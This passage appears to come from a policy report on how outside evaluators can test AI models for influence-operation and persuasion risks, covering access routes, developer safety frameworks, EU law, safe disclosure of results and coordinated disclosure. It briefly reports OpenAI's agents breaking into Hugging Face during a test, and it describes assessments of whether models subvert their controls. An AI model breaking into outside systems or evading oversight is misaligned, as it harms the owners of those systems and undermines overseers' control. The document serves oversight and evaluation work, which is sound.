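The sum also treats each person separately. Real readers discuss what they have seen, opponents reply, and people who suspect that a forum is full of bots may stop trusting the genuine posts. Someone with ChatGPT's weights could have generated letters like those Dark Clark's operators claimed to have sent to schools in Lima. They would still have needed the Peruvian press to learn that a school had held the event.

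## How can outside evaluators obtain that access?

The developer of a closed model controls access to its helpful-only version, its internals and the records of its use. An outside evaluator can get that access only if the developer agrees or a law requires the developer to provide it. Which of these applies also affects who pays for the work and who decides what the evaluator can publish.

| Route | Who qualifies | What they may see | Who pays | Who controls publication |
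|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API account | Anyone who accepts the terms of use | Replies from the product on sale | The researcher | The researcher |
| Researcher programme | Applicants whom the developer approves | Usually the same replies | The developer gives credits, and the researcher covers the rest | Mostly the researcher, within the programme's terms |
| Contract with a developer | Organisations that the developer chooses | What the contract lists, which can include unreleased models and source code | Depends on the contract | Both sides, often after the developer has reviewed the text |
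| Government institute | Public bodies that have an agreement with the developer | Often unreleased models | Taxpayers | The institute, within the agreement |
| Legal right | Regulators and the experts they appoint | What the law lists | Mostly the regulator | The regulator |

### Ordinary accounts and the risk of a ban

The main advantage of an ordinary account is independence. A university team can rank four companies' chatbots by persuasiveness without asking any of the companies to approve the research question, the staff or the paper. OpenAI and Anthropic have also run programmes that give approved researchers free API credits. These credits help most with automated tests, because much of the budget for a persuasion experiment goes to participants.

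However, the developer can close the account. This risk is especially high in studies of influence operations, because an automated monitor can't distinguish a researcher who requests 300 deceptive articles from a propagandist. Researchers may also fear being sued for breaking the terms of use or bypassing a safeguard.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) propose in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers promise not to sue researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for the research (a technical safe harbour). The promises would cover people who do research in good faith and follow the rules for reporting weaknesses. A propagandist could pretend to be a researcher, so they suggest that developers let independent bodies such as universities vet applicants, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

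Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where participants also called for safe harbours. In her keynote there, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

A safe harbour would make outside research less risky, but the researcher would still see only the model's replies to her own account. It would also bind only the developer. The University of Zurich team could not have used one to answer Reddit's complaints about the trauma survivors it invented, because the people harmed were on Reddit, which the developer does not run.

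### Do developers track this risk at all?

Deeper access usually requires a contract, and developers mostly seek outside help with risks they already test for. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm evaluations or claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. An evaluator who wants to examine persuasion has a much weaker case for access if the developer has made no claim about it.

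The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, published in 2023, included persuasion among the risks it tracked, and the company's report on GPT-4o rated that model's persuasion risk as medium. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A risk must meet five criteria to be tracked. The table applies these criteria to influence operations.

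| Criterion | What it requires | Do influence operations meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Perhaps, for instance through incitement to mass violence, though many other causes would have to combine |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Only partly, since persuasion scores are a poor guide to a campaign's effect |
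| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Rarely |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost | In part: fake accounts are old, but cheap one-to-one conversations with millions of people are new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Unclear, since beliefs can change back but an election result is hard to undo |

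OpenAI concludes that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, without going through them one by one. The conclusion is reasonable under OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But that definition covers only deaths, injuries and financial losses, so a campaign could change the result of a referendum and still fall outside it.

The framework also lists Research Categories, which are capabilities that fail the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. These include nuclear weapons and several kinds of autonomous behaviour, but not persuasion. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects to both omissions. The second is harder to defend, because a Research Category commits OpenAI only to study the threat, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible. If persuasion is hard to measure, the need for better tests is a reason to include it.

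OpenAI says it bans using its products to manipulate political views, studies how persuasive its models are, and investigates influence operations. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

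The change matters to outsiders because OpenAI makes several promises about tracked risks that it does not make about persuasion. For tracked risks, it promises to publish capability results for major releases, to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, and to work with third parties when it thinks a release needs deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available.

Suppose an outside team finds that a new OpenAI model refuses every request to help with the pipeline campaign. If the subject were cyberattacks, the team could compare the refusals with OpenAI's own capability result and look for faults in how the company reached it. For influence operations, there may be no published result to check, and the team would not know whether the model is as weak as the worst performer in Anthropic's simulated campaigns or stronger than the best.

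### Three companies' thresholds for manipulation

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, does include influence operations and election interference in its definition of harmful manipulation. It has three capability tiers for each of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and believes monitoring after release may address such risks better than testing before release.

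Some evidence supports that view. OpenAI uncovered Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines by investigating accounts, and a persuasion score would not have revealed either operation. But before releasing a new model, a developer can't use monitoring to measure how much the model would add to a campaign. Monitoring also can't detect campaigns run on open-weight models or stolen weights.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. A model at this level could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company had developed new evaluations, some with human participants.

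The April 2026 revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps the threshold but still calls it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, and if severe harm could reasonably follow. This definition fits a chatbot that manipulates its own users better than it fits the pipeline campaign, in which most voters would read posts from fake farmers and never interact with the model. A model could therefore be extremely useful to the firm and stay below the threshold.

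Google DeepMind recommends a moderate level of security against theft for a model that reaches the threshold, because it believes this kind of harm develops more slowly than others and that society can defend against it. The company involves external parties "where required or appropriate", which gives outside evaluators no right to take part.

Anthropic's two thresholds relate more closely to influence operations, since they concern how much of a campaign a model can run by itself. The company has also published scores from its simulated campaigns. Outsiders can't reproduce those scores without the helpful-only models, but they can question whether the scores support the company's conclusions.

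These policies may soon change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the existing thresholds. The reasons it gave concerned cybersecurity and a break-in by its own agents, so there is little sign that persuasion will return to the framework.

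### What became of the September 2026 pledges

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The break-in led to new promises of access in September. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It gives evaluators no right they could enforce in court.

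On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that, depending on what each assessment needs, their access may include source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, saved versions of models from different stages of training, and discussions with staff.

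An API account offers nothing like this, but none of the announced projects is about influence operations:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four lines of inquiry, all about whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as intended, and monitoring. Its work centres on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward.
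- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after post-training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Critics mainly object to the limits on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessment team and choose which staff the team speaks to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

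In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who can help outsiders find their blind spots. She also objected that none of them could read the company's internal messages. An evaluator of influence operations would need to talk to staff too, since the investigators who read suspicious accounts know which cases they couldn't prove or never published.

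OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and its choice of partners but argues that the pilot doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. That seems right, because an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without the company choosing them in advance.

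The pilot still allows far more time on site than earlier visits did. Three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack, or at most 18 working days in total. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, or about 500 working days if they all work full time. A team with that much time could run several simulated campaigns or study a sample of banned accounts, if a contract covered those subjects.

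Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. It calls this "meta-transparency". An assessor who isn't allowed to describe a withheld document can still report that OpenAI withheld something relevant, so readers know how far to trust the conclusions.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims. This would also be a good design for evaluations of influence operations, but the developer has to make a claim first. OpenAI, for example, could state that its monitoring catches most covert campaigns before they have made a given number of requests.

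### Government institutes and evaluators' standards

Government institutes can offer developers secure facilities and legal powers to keep information secret, which universities usually lack. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release under voluntary agreements. Researchers can get this access by joining or working with an institute, but the developer can still decline a test.

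Researchers at the British institute worked with the University of Oxford and others on the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues that compared persuasion methods across 707 issues. Those experiments needed no special access to a model, so a government institute can also help by contributing money and staff.

Standards might make developers more willing to give other evaluators access. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is guidance for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It is the network's first such guidance, according to UK AISI (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has its own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency.

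A standard gives developers a better way to judge evaluators than reputation. It also gives evaluators a published reason to refuse terms that would make their work worthless. But neither document requires developers to give anyone access.

### What European law adds

The European Union comes closest to providing a legal basis for outside tests of manipulation. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes a way to meet them. Independent experts prepared the code, and companies can choose whether to sign it (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

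ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists harmful manipulation among the four categories of risk that signatories must always consider. For each risk, they must develop scenarios of how it could arise and then analyse it using methods that include model evaluations. Signatories therefore can't exclude manipulation from their assessments on the grounds that it would kill too few people.

The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), also addresses several of the problems that outside evaluators face:

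- **External evaluators.** Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own staff. Technology's Legal Edge notes that this duty survived earlier discussions about removing it.
- **Model versions.** After release, signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model version most capable in the relevant risk, and to the one with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version.
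- **Protection.** Signatories don't retaliate, by legal or technical means, against evaluators who follow rules on matters such as user data, public safety and responsible disclosure.
- **Publication.** The developer can't normally hold up findings for more than 30 business days.

On paper, this would give an outside team a safe harbour and the helpful-only model it needs for a simulated campaign, but the exemptions could take much of that away. A signatory doesn't need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Both conditions are easier to argue for manipulation than for cyberattacks, because few organisations can run a controlled persuasion experiment and researchers don't agree on which test would establish that two models are equally safe. The signatory also sets the criteria for who receives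 access after release.

OpenAI describes its practice in looser terms than the Code uses. It says it "may" consult external experts, and that this "may" include independent evaluators. That wording doesn't show whether anyone outside the company has tested its models for manipulation.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. For an evaluation, it can require access to the model through an API or by further technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Independent researchers have none of these powers, but they could give the Commission evidence that a company's assessment of manipulation is wrong, or serve as its experts.

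Outside evaluators have a stronger right to data from social media. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, vetted researchers who study risks to European society can request non-public data from very large platforms. They could use it to trace the accounts that spread the pipeline posts, but it wouldn't show them the prompts behind the posts.

American law offers outside evaluators less. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but gives outsiders no right to test a model. OpenAI wrote its framework partly for this law. Its examples of catastrophic harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and influence operations would seldom cause either.

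### Why developers limit access

Developers' most serious reason for refusing this access is security. A helpful-only model that scores well in a simulated campaign would also be useful in a real one, and every extra login is another chance for someone to steal it. This is a good reason to supervise the sessions, but it doesn't justify refusing the test, since the evaluator never needs to hold the weights.

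Trade secrets are a weaker reason here. An evaluator can judge whether a model can manage two hundred fake farmers without knowing how the developer trained it. Secrecy matters more for embedded teams that read source code, and OpenAI's protocols for them include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

A developer may also doubt the quality of outside work. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material to review in a six-day visit that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator acknowledged that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. The short visit probably contributed to the problem, which is partly an argument for longer visits.

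User privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because most of the conversations in the usage records are innocent. If the developer searches the records itself to protect users, it also decides what counts as suspicious. With the developer's consent, an evaluator could test that judgement by creating accounts that imitate an influence campaign and checking how many of them the developer's staff find.

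This kind of check is more important because OpenAI prefers monitoring to tests before release. If the company relies on catching operators after they start, the evidence that its approach works is in its usage records, and outsiders have less access to those records than to the model.

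## What can evaluators publish without giving away a harmful method?

An evaluator with access to a helpful-only model may find out how to make it run a better influence campaign. Other researchers need details to check her result, but a propagandist could use some of the same details. Some parts of a report are much more dangerous than others, so she can withhold those and publish the rest.

### What each part of a report gives away

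Suppose she has tested whether a model can run the pipeline campaign on a simulated platform.

| Part of the report | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A risk to prepare for | Almost nothing, since the idea is old | Whether the conclusion answers it |
| Test design | A way to run comparable tests | Little from an outline, more from a detailed scoring rubric | Whether the score measures what it should |
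| Prompts and tools | The means to reproduce a failure and fix it | A method to reuse | Whether the result recurs |
| Outputs | Examples for detection software | Ready-made material, and examples for training another model | Whether the scoring was fair |
| Scores | A sense of how urgent the problem is | A hint about which model to use | Whether the conclusion follows |
| Conclusion | A basis for decisions | Very little | Nothing without the other parts |

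The prompts and tools need the most protection. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but cautions that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. In a persuasion study, the prompt that produced the highest score is one such method.

The rubric is harder to publish safely. Readers need it to understand the score, but a rubric that gives points for realistic technique is also a checklist for running an effective influence campaign.

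### Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it held back the largest versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security: attackers would build their own version anyway, defenders needed to study the threat, and secrecy was poor protection. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and released their version to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that the comparison with computer security is misleading.

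In their framework, publication helps an attacker only if he wouldn't have had the method otherwise and is able to use it. As a rough formula:

extra help = (1 − chance of getting the method anyway) × (chance of being able to use it)

The extra help an attacker gets from a published method can be estimated by multiplying the chance that they wouldn't discover it alone by the chance that they could use it well. Suppose the method is a new way of instructing a model to persuade, and the numbers are invented. An intelligence agency has a 90% chance of discovering it and could certainly use it, so the extra help is 0.1. An amateur would never discover it but has a 5% chance of using it well, which gives 0.05. The marketing firm in the pipeline campaign has a 10% chance of discovering it and an 80% chance of using it well, which gives 0.72. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability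 the "Goldilocks zone". They expect finished code to help less capable attackers most, and a strong scientific insight to help more capable ones.

They reject the common defence that another team will soon publish the same thing. Every team could use that excuse, so a researcher should ask what she would want the whole field to decide.

Publication helps defenders only if they can act on it. They usually can when the problem is a software flaw, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, which is useful and very hard to change. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. Their framework leaves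 out other benefits of openness, though they note that openness helps outsiders hold laboratories to account.

Much of this pessimism applies to persuasion, because an audience can't install a patch, and people who respond to warnings by distrusting everything will also distrust accurate reporting. An instruction that makes a model write persuasively is only text, so an operator can try it on any model, including an open-weight one that no developer monitors. Platforms can still remove fake accounts, but this doesn't make people harder to persuade.

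Such instructions may not work equally well on every model. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the most effective instruction was to rely on facts and evidence, but it seemed to make GPT-5 less persuasive when Chen and colleagues tried it. Publishing this instruction probably helped operators little, since arguing with facts is an obvious idea, and it let other researchers test whether the advantage held for other models.

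A tool that measures persuasion can be riskier to release than a prompt. Anyone with a copy of Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model, for example, could use it to pick the most persuasive of several drafts. Detection software can be misused in a similar way, to discard the articles it catches. Zellers and colleagues, who built the Grover model to generate fake news for research, removed the articles that their detector caught and found that the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

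After a researcher published a basic test of AI persuasion, a reader commented online that it was poorly designed. The reader hesitated to help improve it because better measurement of persuasion would contribute directly to a dangerous capability, but also wondered whether anyone would notice models becoming more persuasive without such tests. The researcher admitted to having been conflicted, and thought the likeliest misuse was by government agents who would build software around open models to message people on Facebook. Detecting persuasion could also help defenders, for instance by triggering a warning on a manipulative email. The researcher agreed to consider sharing any improvements to the test only with safety organisations.

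It makes sense for evaluators to withhold a harmful method, but not the score it produces. If a team has a better method and publishes only the result of a basic test, the public gets an estimate that the team knows is too low. The team could instead publish the higher score without describing the method, so attackers would learn that a better method exists but not what it is.

### Publishing results without the method

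The simplest technique is to publish aggregate scores. An evaluator who tries eight instructions can report that the best one had an effect two points larger than a plain instruction, without revealing which one it was. She should also report the number of runs, the spread of results and the rule for choosing the best, since readers can't otherwise tell a real gain from luck. Totals for each stage of a campaign, such as content or distribution, are more informative than one overall score. Results for individual prompts come closer to revealing the method, because they show which prompts worked.

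A relative comparison helps readers interpret an unfamiliar score. In the simulated pipeline campaign, the evaluator could ask experienced campaign staff to use the same tools for the same number of simulated weeks, then report the model's score as a percentage of theirs. A comparison with an older model is cheaper but less informative, because a model that scores 20% higher than its predecessor could still be useless, or the predecessor might already have been good enough. A human baseline helps only if the people are competent and have a fair chance to learn the tools.

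Private test items keep dangerous material out of circulation and prevent developers from training a model on the answers. A team might write 200 tasks, publish 20 and keep the rest private. It should choose the public tasks at random from those that are safe to release, and say how many it excluded as unsafe. With 20 tasks, a success rate has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so the sample shows outsiders what the tasks are like but is too small to confirm the overall score.

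*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar division of labour. Open benchmarks are an inexpensive first screen, and experts run a closed test with sensitive details if the model's score suggests high potential for misuse. For influence operations, the first screen would need a helpful-only version of the model, because a model that refuses would score low and never reach the closed test.

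In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposes publishing every question but only a hash of each answer. A hash function turns text into a string of characters and is practically impossible to reverse, but someone who already knows an answer can hash it and look for a match. The answers must be exact, because changing one character produces a completely different hash. They must also be hard to guess, because an attacker can hash a list of candidates. Bricman suggests making the calculation slow, at about one guess per minute on one core of an ordinary processor. At that rate, a list of 10,000 candidates would take about a week, though a language model could shorten the search by putting the likeliest answers first.

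This could work for a test of obscure facts but not for a test of persuasion, because a good argument against the pipeline has no single correct wording. The method also can't stop a model from withholding information it could provide.

### Who gets to see the rest?

A tiered report gives different readers different amounts of detail. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, distinguishes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, controlled access for vetted people, and delayed release. Navaie compares this to the pharmaceutical industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how to synthesise the drug. The analogy works less well for persuasion experiments, because the treatment is often the prompt itself, and publishing the prompt lets readers reproduce the method.

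Secrecy can also hide weak work. Navaie therefore proposes that a committee approve each restriction. The committee would consist of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected with the study, and at least one outside expert on the subject. It would have to state:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible and how serious the harm is
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
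- which level of disclosure applies
- when to reconsider the restriction

A public log would list the kinds of material the team has withheld, who approved the decision to withhold it and when they will review that decision. Outsiders could challenge the decision without seeing the material. This procedure would suit influence tests well. The review date would be particularly useful because a prompt that gives an operator an advantage this year may be common knowledge next year.

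When the evaluator works inside a company, the developer will also want some control over what is published. Charnock and colleagues point out in their earlier paper on access that details of safeguards, such as the thresholds at which filters act, allow more targeted tests but could help an attacker if they leaked. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers be able to redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluator would have the final say over the text and would state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. They also warn that announcing only that an assessment took place could create a false sense of security.

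Practice falls short of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, explained the significance of the redactions in their report on the Hugging Face attack, but their terms let OpenAI redact almost any non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers several developers, notes that it omits some context without marking each omission.

A trusted third-party reviewer can provide stronger evidence by repeating the test with the full protocol and supervised access to the same model version. She also rescores some of the original transcripts without seeing the first scores, then publishes her own result and says whether she agrees with the evaluators' conclusion. She and the evaluators should decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept, because two medians, each from eight runs, can differ by chance.

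Independent checks of this kind seem to be rare. Navaie looked for them in a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment and found none. One person did all the coding, and with so few papers, the true share that include such checks could be as high as 28%.

### Committing to a protocol in advance

Suppose the model in the pipeline test scores 26, and the evaluator then announces that the pass mark was 28. If the protocol is private, nobody else can tell whether she chose 28 before or after seeing the result. A cryptographic commitment fixes the protocol in advance without revealing it. *Trust but Verify* (2021) compares this to handing someone a message in a locked box.

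The evaluator combines the protocol with a random value and publishes a hash of the result before running the test. Afterwards, she gives the protocol and the random value to a reviewer, who recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the published one.

A toy version is small enough to check on a calculator. Let the protocol be just the pass mark, 28, and the random value 417. The toy hash joins them into one number, squares it, and keeps the remainder after division by 9,973:

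28,417² = 807,525,889, which leaves a remainder of 2,106

The evaluator publishes 2,106. If she later claims the pass mark was 24, the reviewer squares 24,417, gets a remainder of 3,949 instead of 2,106, and knows the claim is false.

The random value keeps the pass mark secret. Without it, anyone could hash all 33 whole numbers from 0 to 32 and see which one matched. A real commitment uses a far longer random value, since a computer could try every three-digit one in an instant. It also needs a much better hash. In the toy version, the evaluator could cheat by claiming the random value was 7,823, because 247,823² also leaves a remainder of 2,106. With a standard function such as SHA-256, finding such a match is practically impossible.

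A match proves only that the protocol hasn't changed since she published the hash. The test could still be a poor one, and she could have ignored the protocol or invented the scores. She could also publish hashes of five protocols with different pass marks and reveal only the one that suits her. To rule this out, she should list every hash in a public register and account for all of them. Readers who never see the protocol still have to trust the reviewer.

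### Can a reader check the claim about Opus 5?

In its July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports a test of simulated influence campaigns, with median scores of 23.5 out of 32 for voter suppression and 26.0 for domestic polarisation. The card's summary concludes that the helpful-only model "remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". Readers can't interpret the scores or check that conclusion because Anthropic publishes neither the full rubric nor a pass mark.

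The scores are 73% and 81% of the maximum, which doesn't clearly support the description "well below." The missing points could be for essential steps or for minor ones that a person could do in an hour. There is no human baseline, so a reader can't tell whether a professional campaigner would score 20 or 32.

The medians also don't show the spread. Eight runs that score 23, 23, 23, 23, 24, 24, 24 and 24 have a median of 23.5, and so do eight runs that score 14, 14, 15, 15, 32, 32, 32 and 32. In the second case the model would have scored a perfect 32 in half of its runs, and an operator who could make several attempts would care about the best ones.

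In the detailed section of the card, unlike in the summary, Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 would need "substantial human direction for many operational steps" of a real campaign. A model could need help with many steps and still save an operator most of the work. Anthropic had used nearly the same words about Sonnet 5 in that model's June card. In July, Sonnet 5 scored 5 points lower than Opus 5 on voter suppression and 4 points lower on polarisation. If the same conclusion applies to both models, readers need to know what score would change it.

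The June card gives slightly more detail about the scoring, including two of the 70 success criteria then in use, one about the timing of posts and one about adjusting content in response to engagement. It also lets readers compare the old and new versions of the test, because three helpful-only models have scores on both.

| Model | Voter suppression, June | Voter suppression, July | Polarisation, June | Polarisation, July |
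|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.8% | 18.5 | 43.3% | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 67.1% | 24.0 | 46.8% | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | 21.0 | 55.1% | 24.0 |

On voter suppression, Opus 4.8 was ahead of Mythos 5 in June but behind it in July, so no conversion that preserves the order of the scores can turn the June column into the July one. The reversal could be due to the new rubric, the more demanding simulation or chance, and the published figures don't show which.

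The September card makes the July conclusion harder to accept. Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 on voter suppression and 28.5 on polarisation, both within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold, which the July section on influence campaigns doesn't mention. If the range applies to each scenario separately and the scoring hadn't changed, Opus 5 was at most 2.5 points below it on polarisation and at most 6 points below it on voter suppression. The polarisation gap is smaller than the 4 points between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in July. Anthropic may have based its conclusion on an average of the two scores or on other evidence, but it doesn't explain this.

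The conclusion may still be right, and withholding the full rubric is defensible. But Anthropic could publish much more without helping a propagandist: the pass mark and the reason for it, all eight scores for each scenario, the points lost at each stage of the campaign, and the results skilled people got in the same simulation. An outside reviewer could examine the rubric and the transcripts in private. This would be a modest step, since Anthropic already has external evaluators test versions of its models that lack harmlessness training.

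Anthropic's measure of political even-handedness, also in the Opus 5 card, is open source, so outsiders can run its 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The influence test can't be that open because its contents are more dangerous, but Anthropic could have published a hash of the rubric and the pass mark in July. A reviewer could then have confirmed in September that neither had changed when Mythos 5.1 reached the Tier 2 range.

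## Who should be told of a misuse finding, and when?

An evaluator may need to tell some people what she found before she publishes her report. If she has found a way to make a hosted model run the pipeline campaign, the developer could block that method, platforms could look for the fake farmers, and the election authority could prepare voters. Each needs different information, and the referendum may be only weeks away. Computer security has a long-established procedure for a similar problem.

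### Private report, fix, publication

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software. The company writes and distributes a patch, users install it, and the finder then publishes the details. According to the *CVD Guide* from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates such reports, the aim is to minimise the harm that vulnerable products do to society. Finder and company usually agree on a deadline, often 90 days, after which the finder may publish even without a patch, so that the company can't keep the flaw secret by never fixing it.

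The period of secrecy helps only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw on their own. A contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on a security mailing list, doubted this for flaws found with automated tools. An attacker can run the same tool, find the same flaw, and may attack while the software's maintainers are still keeping it secret. If the chance of an attacker finding the flaw were 5% each week (an invented figure), the chance that one had found it would be 19% after four weeks and 49% after 13 weeks, or about 90 days.

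### When there is no patch

Some findings about influence operations fit this procedure well. If a particular kind of request gets past a hosted model's refusals, the developer can retrain the model or add a filter, and a private report gives it time to do so. But if a model argues very persuasively in ordinary political conversations, the developer can't fix that without making the model worse at arguing in general. And no one can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In these cases, an evaluator may be waiting for a fix that never comes.

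The same weakness may also affect several companies' models. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, even experienced researchers have difficulty finding out where to send a report, and the companies that receive one don't normally pass it on. A researcher who finds such a weakness therefore has to contact every affected developer herself.

Unlike the users of faulty software, the voters harmed by an influence operation may never have used the model. Platforms and election authorities can help them without waiting for the developer. The date of the vote also matters more than the developer's schedule. If a referendum is 60 days away, a 90-day disclosure deadline would delay publication until a month after the vote.

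However, it is easier to separate the warning from the method for an influence finding than for a software flaw. Attackers can often work out a software flaw by comparing the patched version with the old one, but a warning that hundreds of accounts posing as locals may appear before a referendum doesn't reveal how to make a model run them. The evaluator can therefore issue the warning within days and keep the method private for months, or permanently. The private report and the deadline are still worth having, but the warning and the method don't need the same publication date.

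### Nine months of GPT-2

In an early attempt to control the timing of disclosure for a whole model, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, from 124 million parameters in February to 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the delays were meant to give OpenAI time to study the risks and others time to adapt. In May, OpenAI also published texts generated by all four sizes so that researchers could build detectors before the largest model was available. Four outside research groups studied the model under agreements with OpenAI, including one at Cornell University that tested how susceptible people were to disinformation generated by the model.

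OpenAI found people discussing misuse on public forums but no direct evidence there that anyone had misused the model. It attributed the discussion to press coverage of its own announcement, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. This is weak evidence that the delay prevented harm, because Solaiman and colleagues could watch amateurs on forums but not intelligence agencies, and nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February.

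The delay also depended on other people's choices. A student at the Technical University of Munich decided not to publish his replication of GPT-2 after talking to researchers, but two students at Brown University published theirs. OpenAI mostly couldn't find out how far other replication efforts had got. Three years later, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

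Solaiman and colleagues expected that they would have to alert the people affected if they found real misuse. They called the right way to do this an "open question", to be worked out with security professionals, policymakers and those who might be harmed.

### Threat reports and flaw reports

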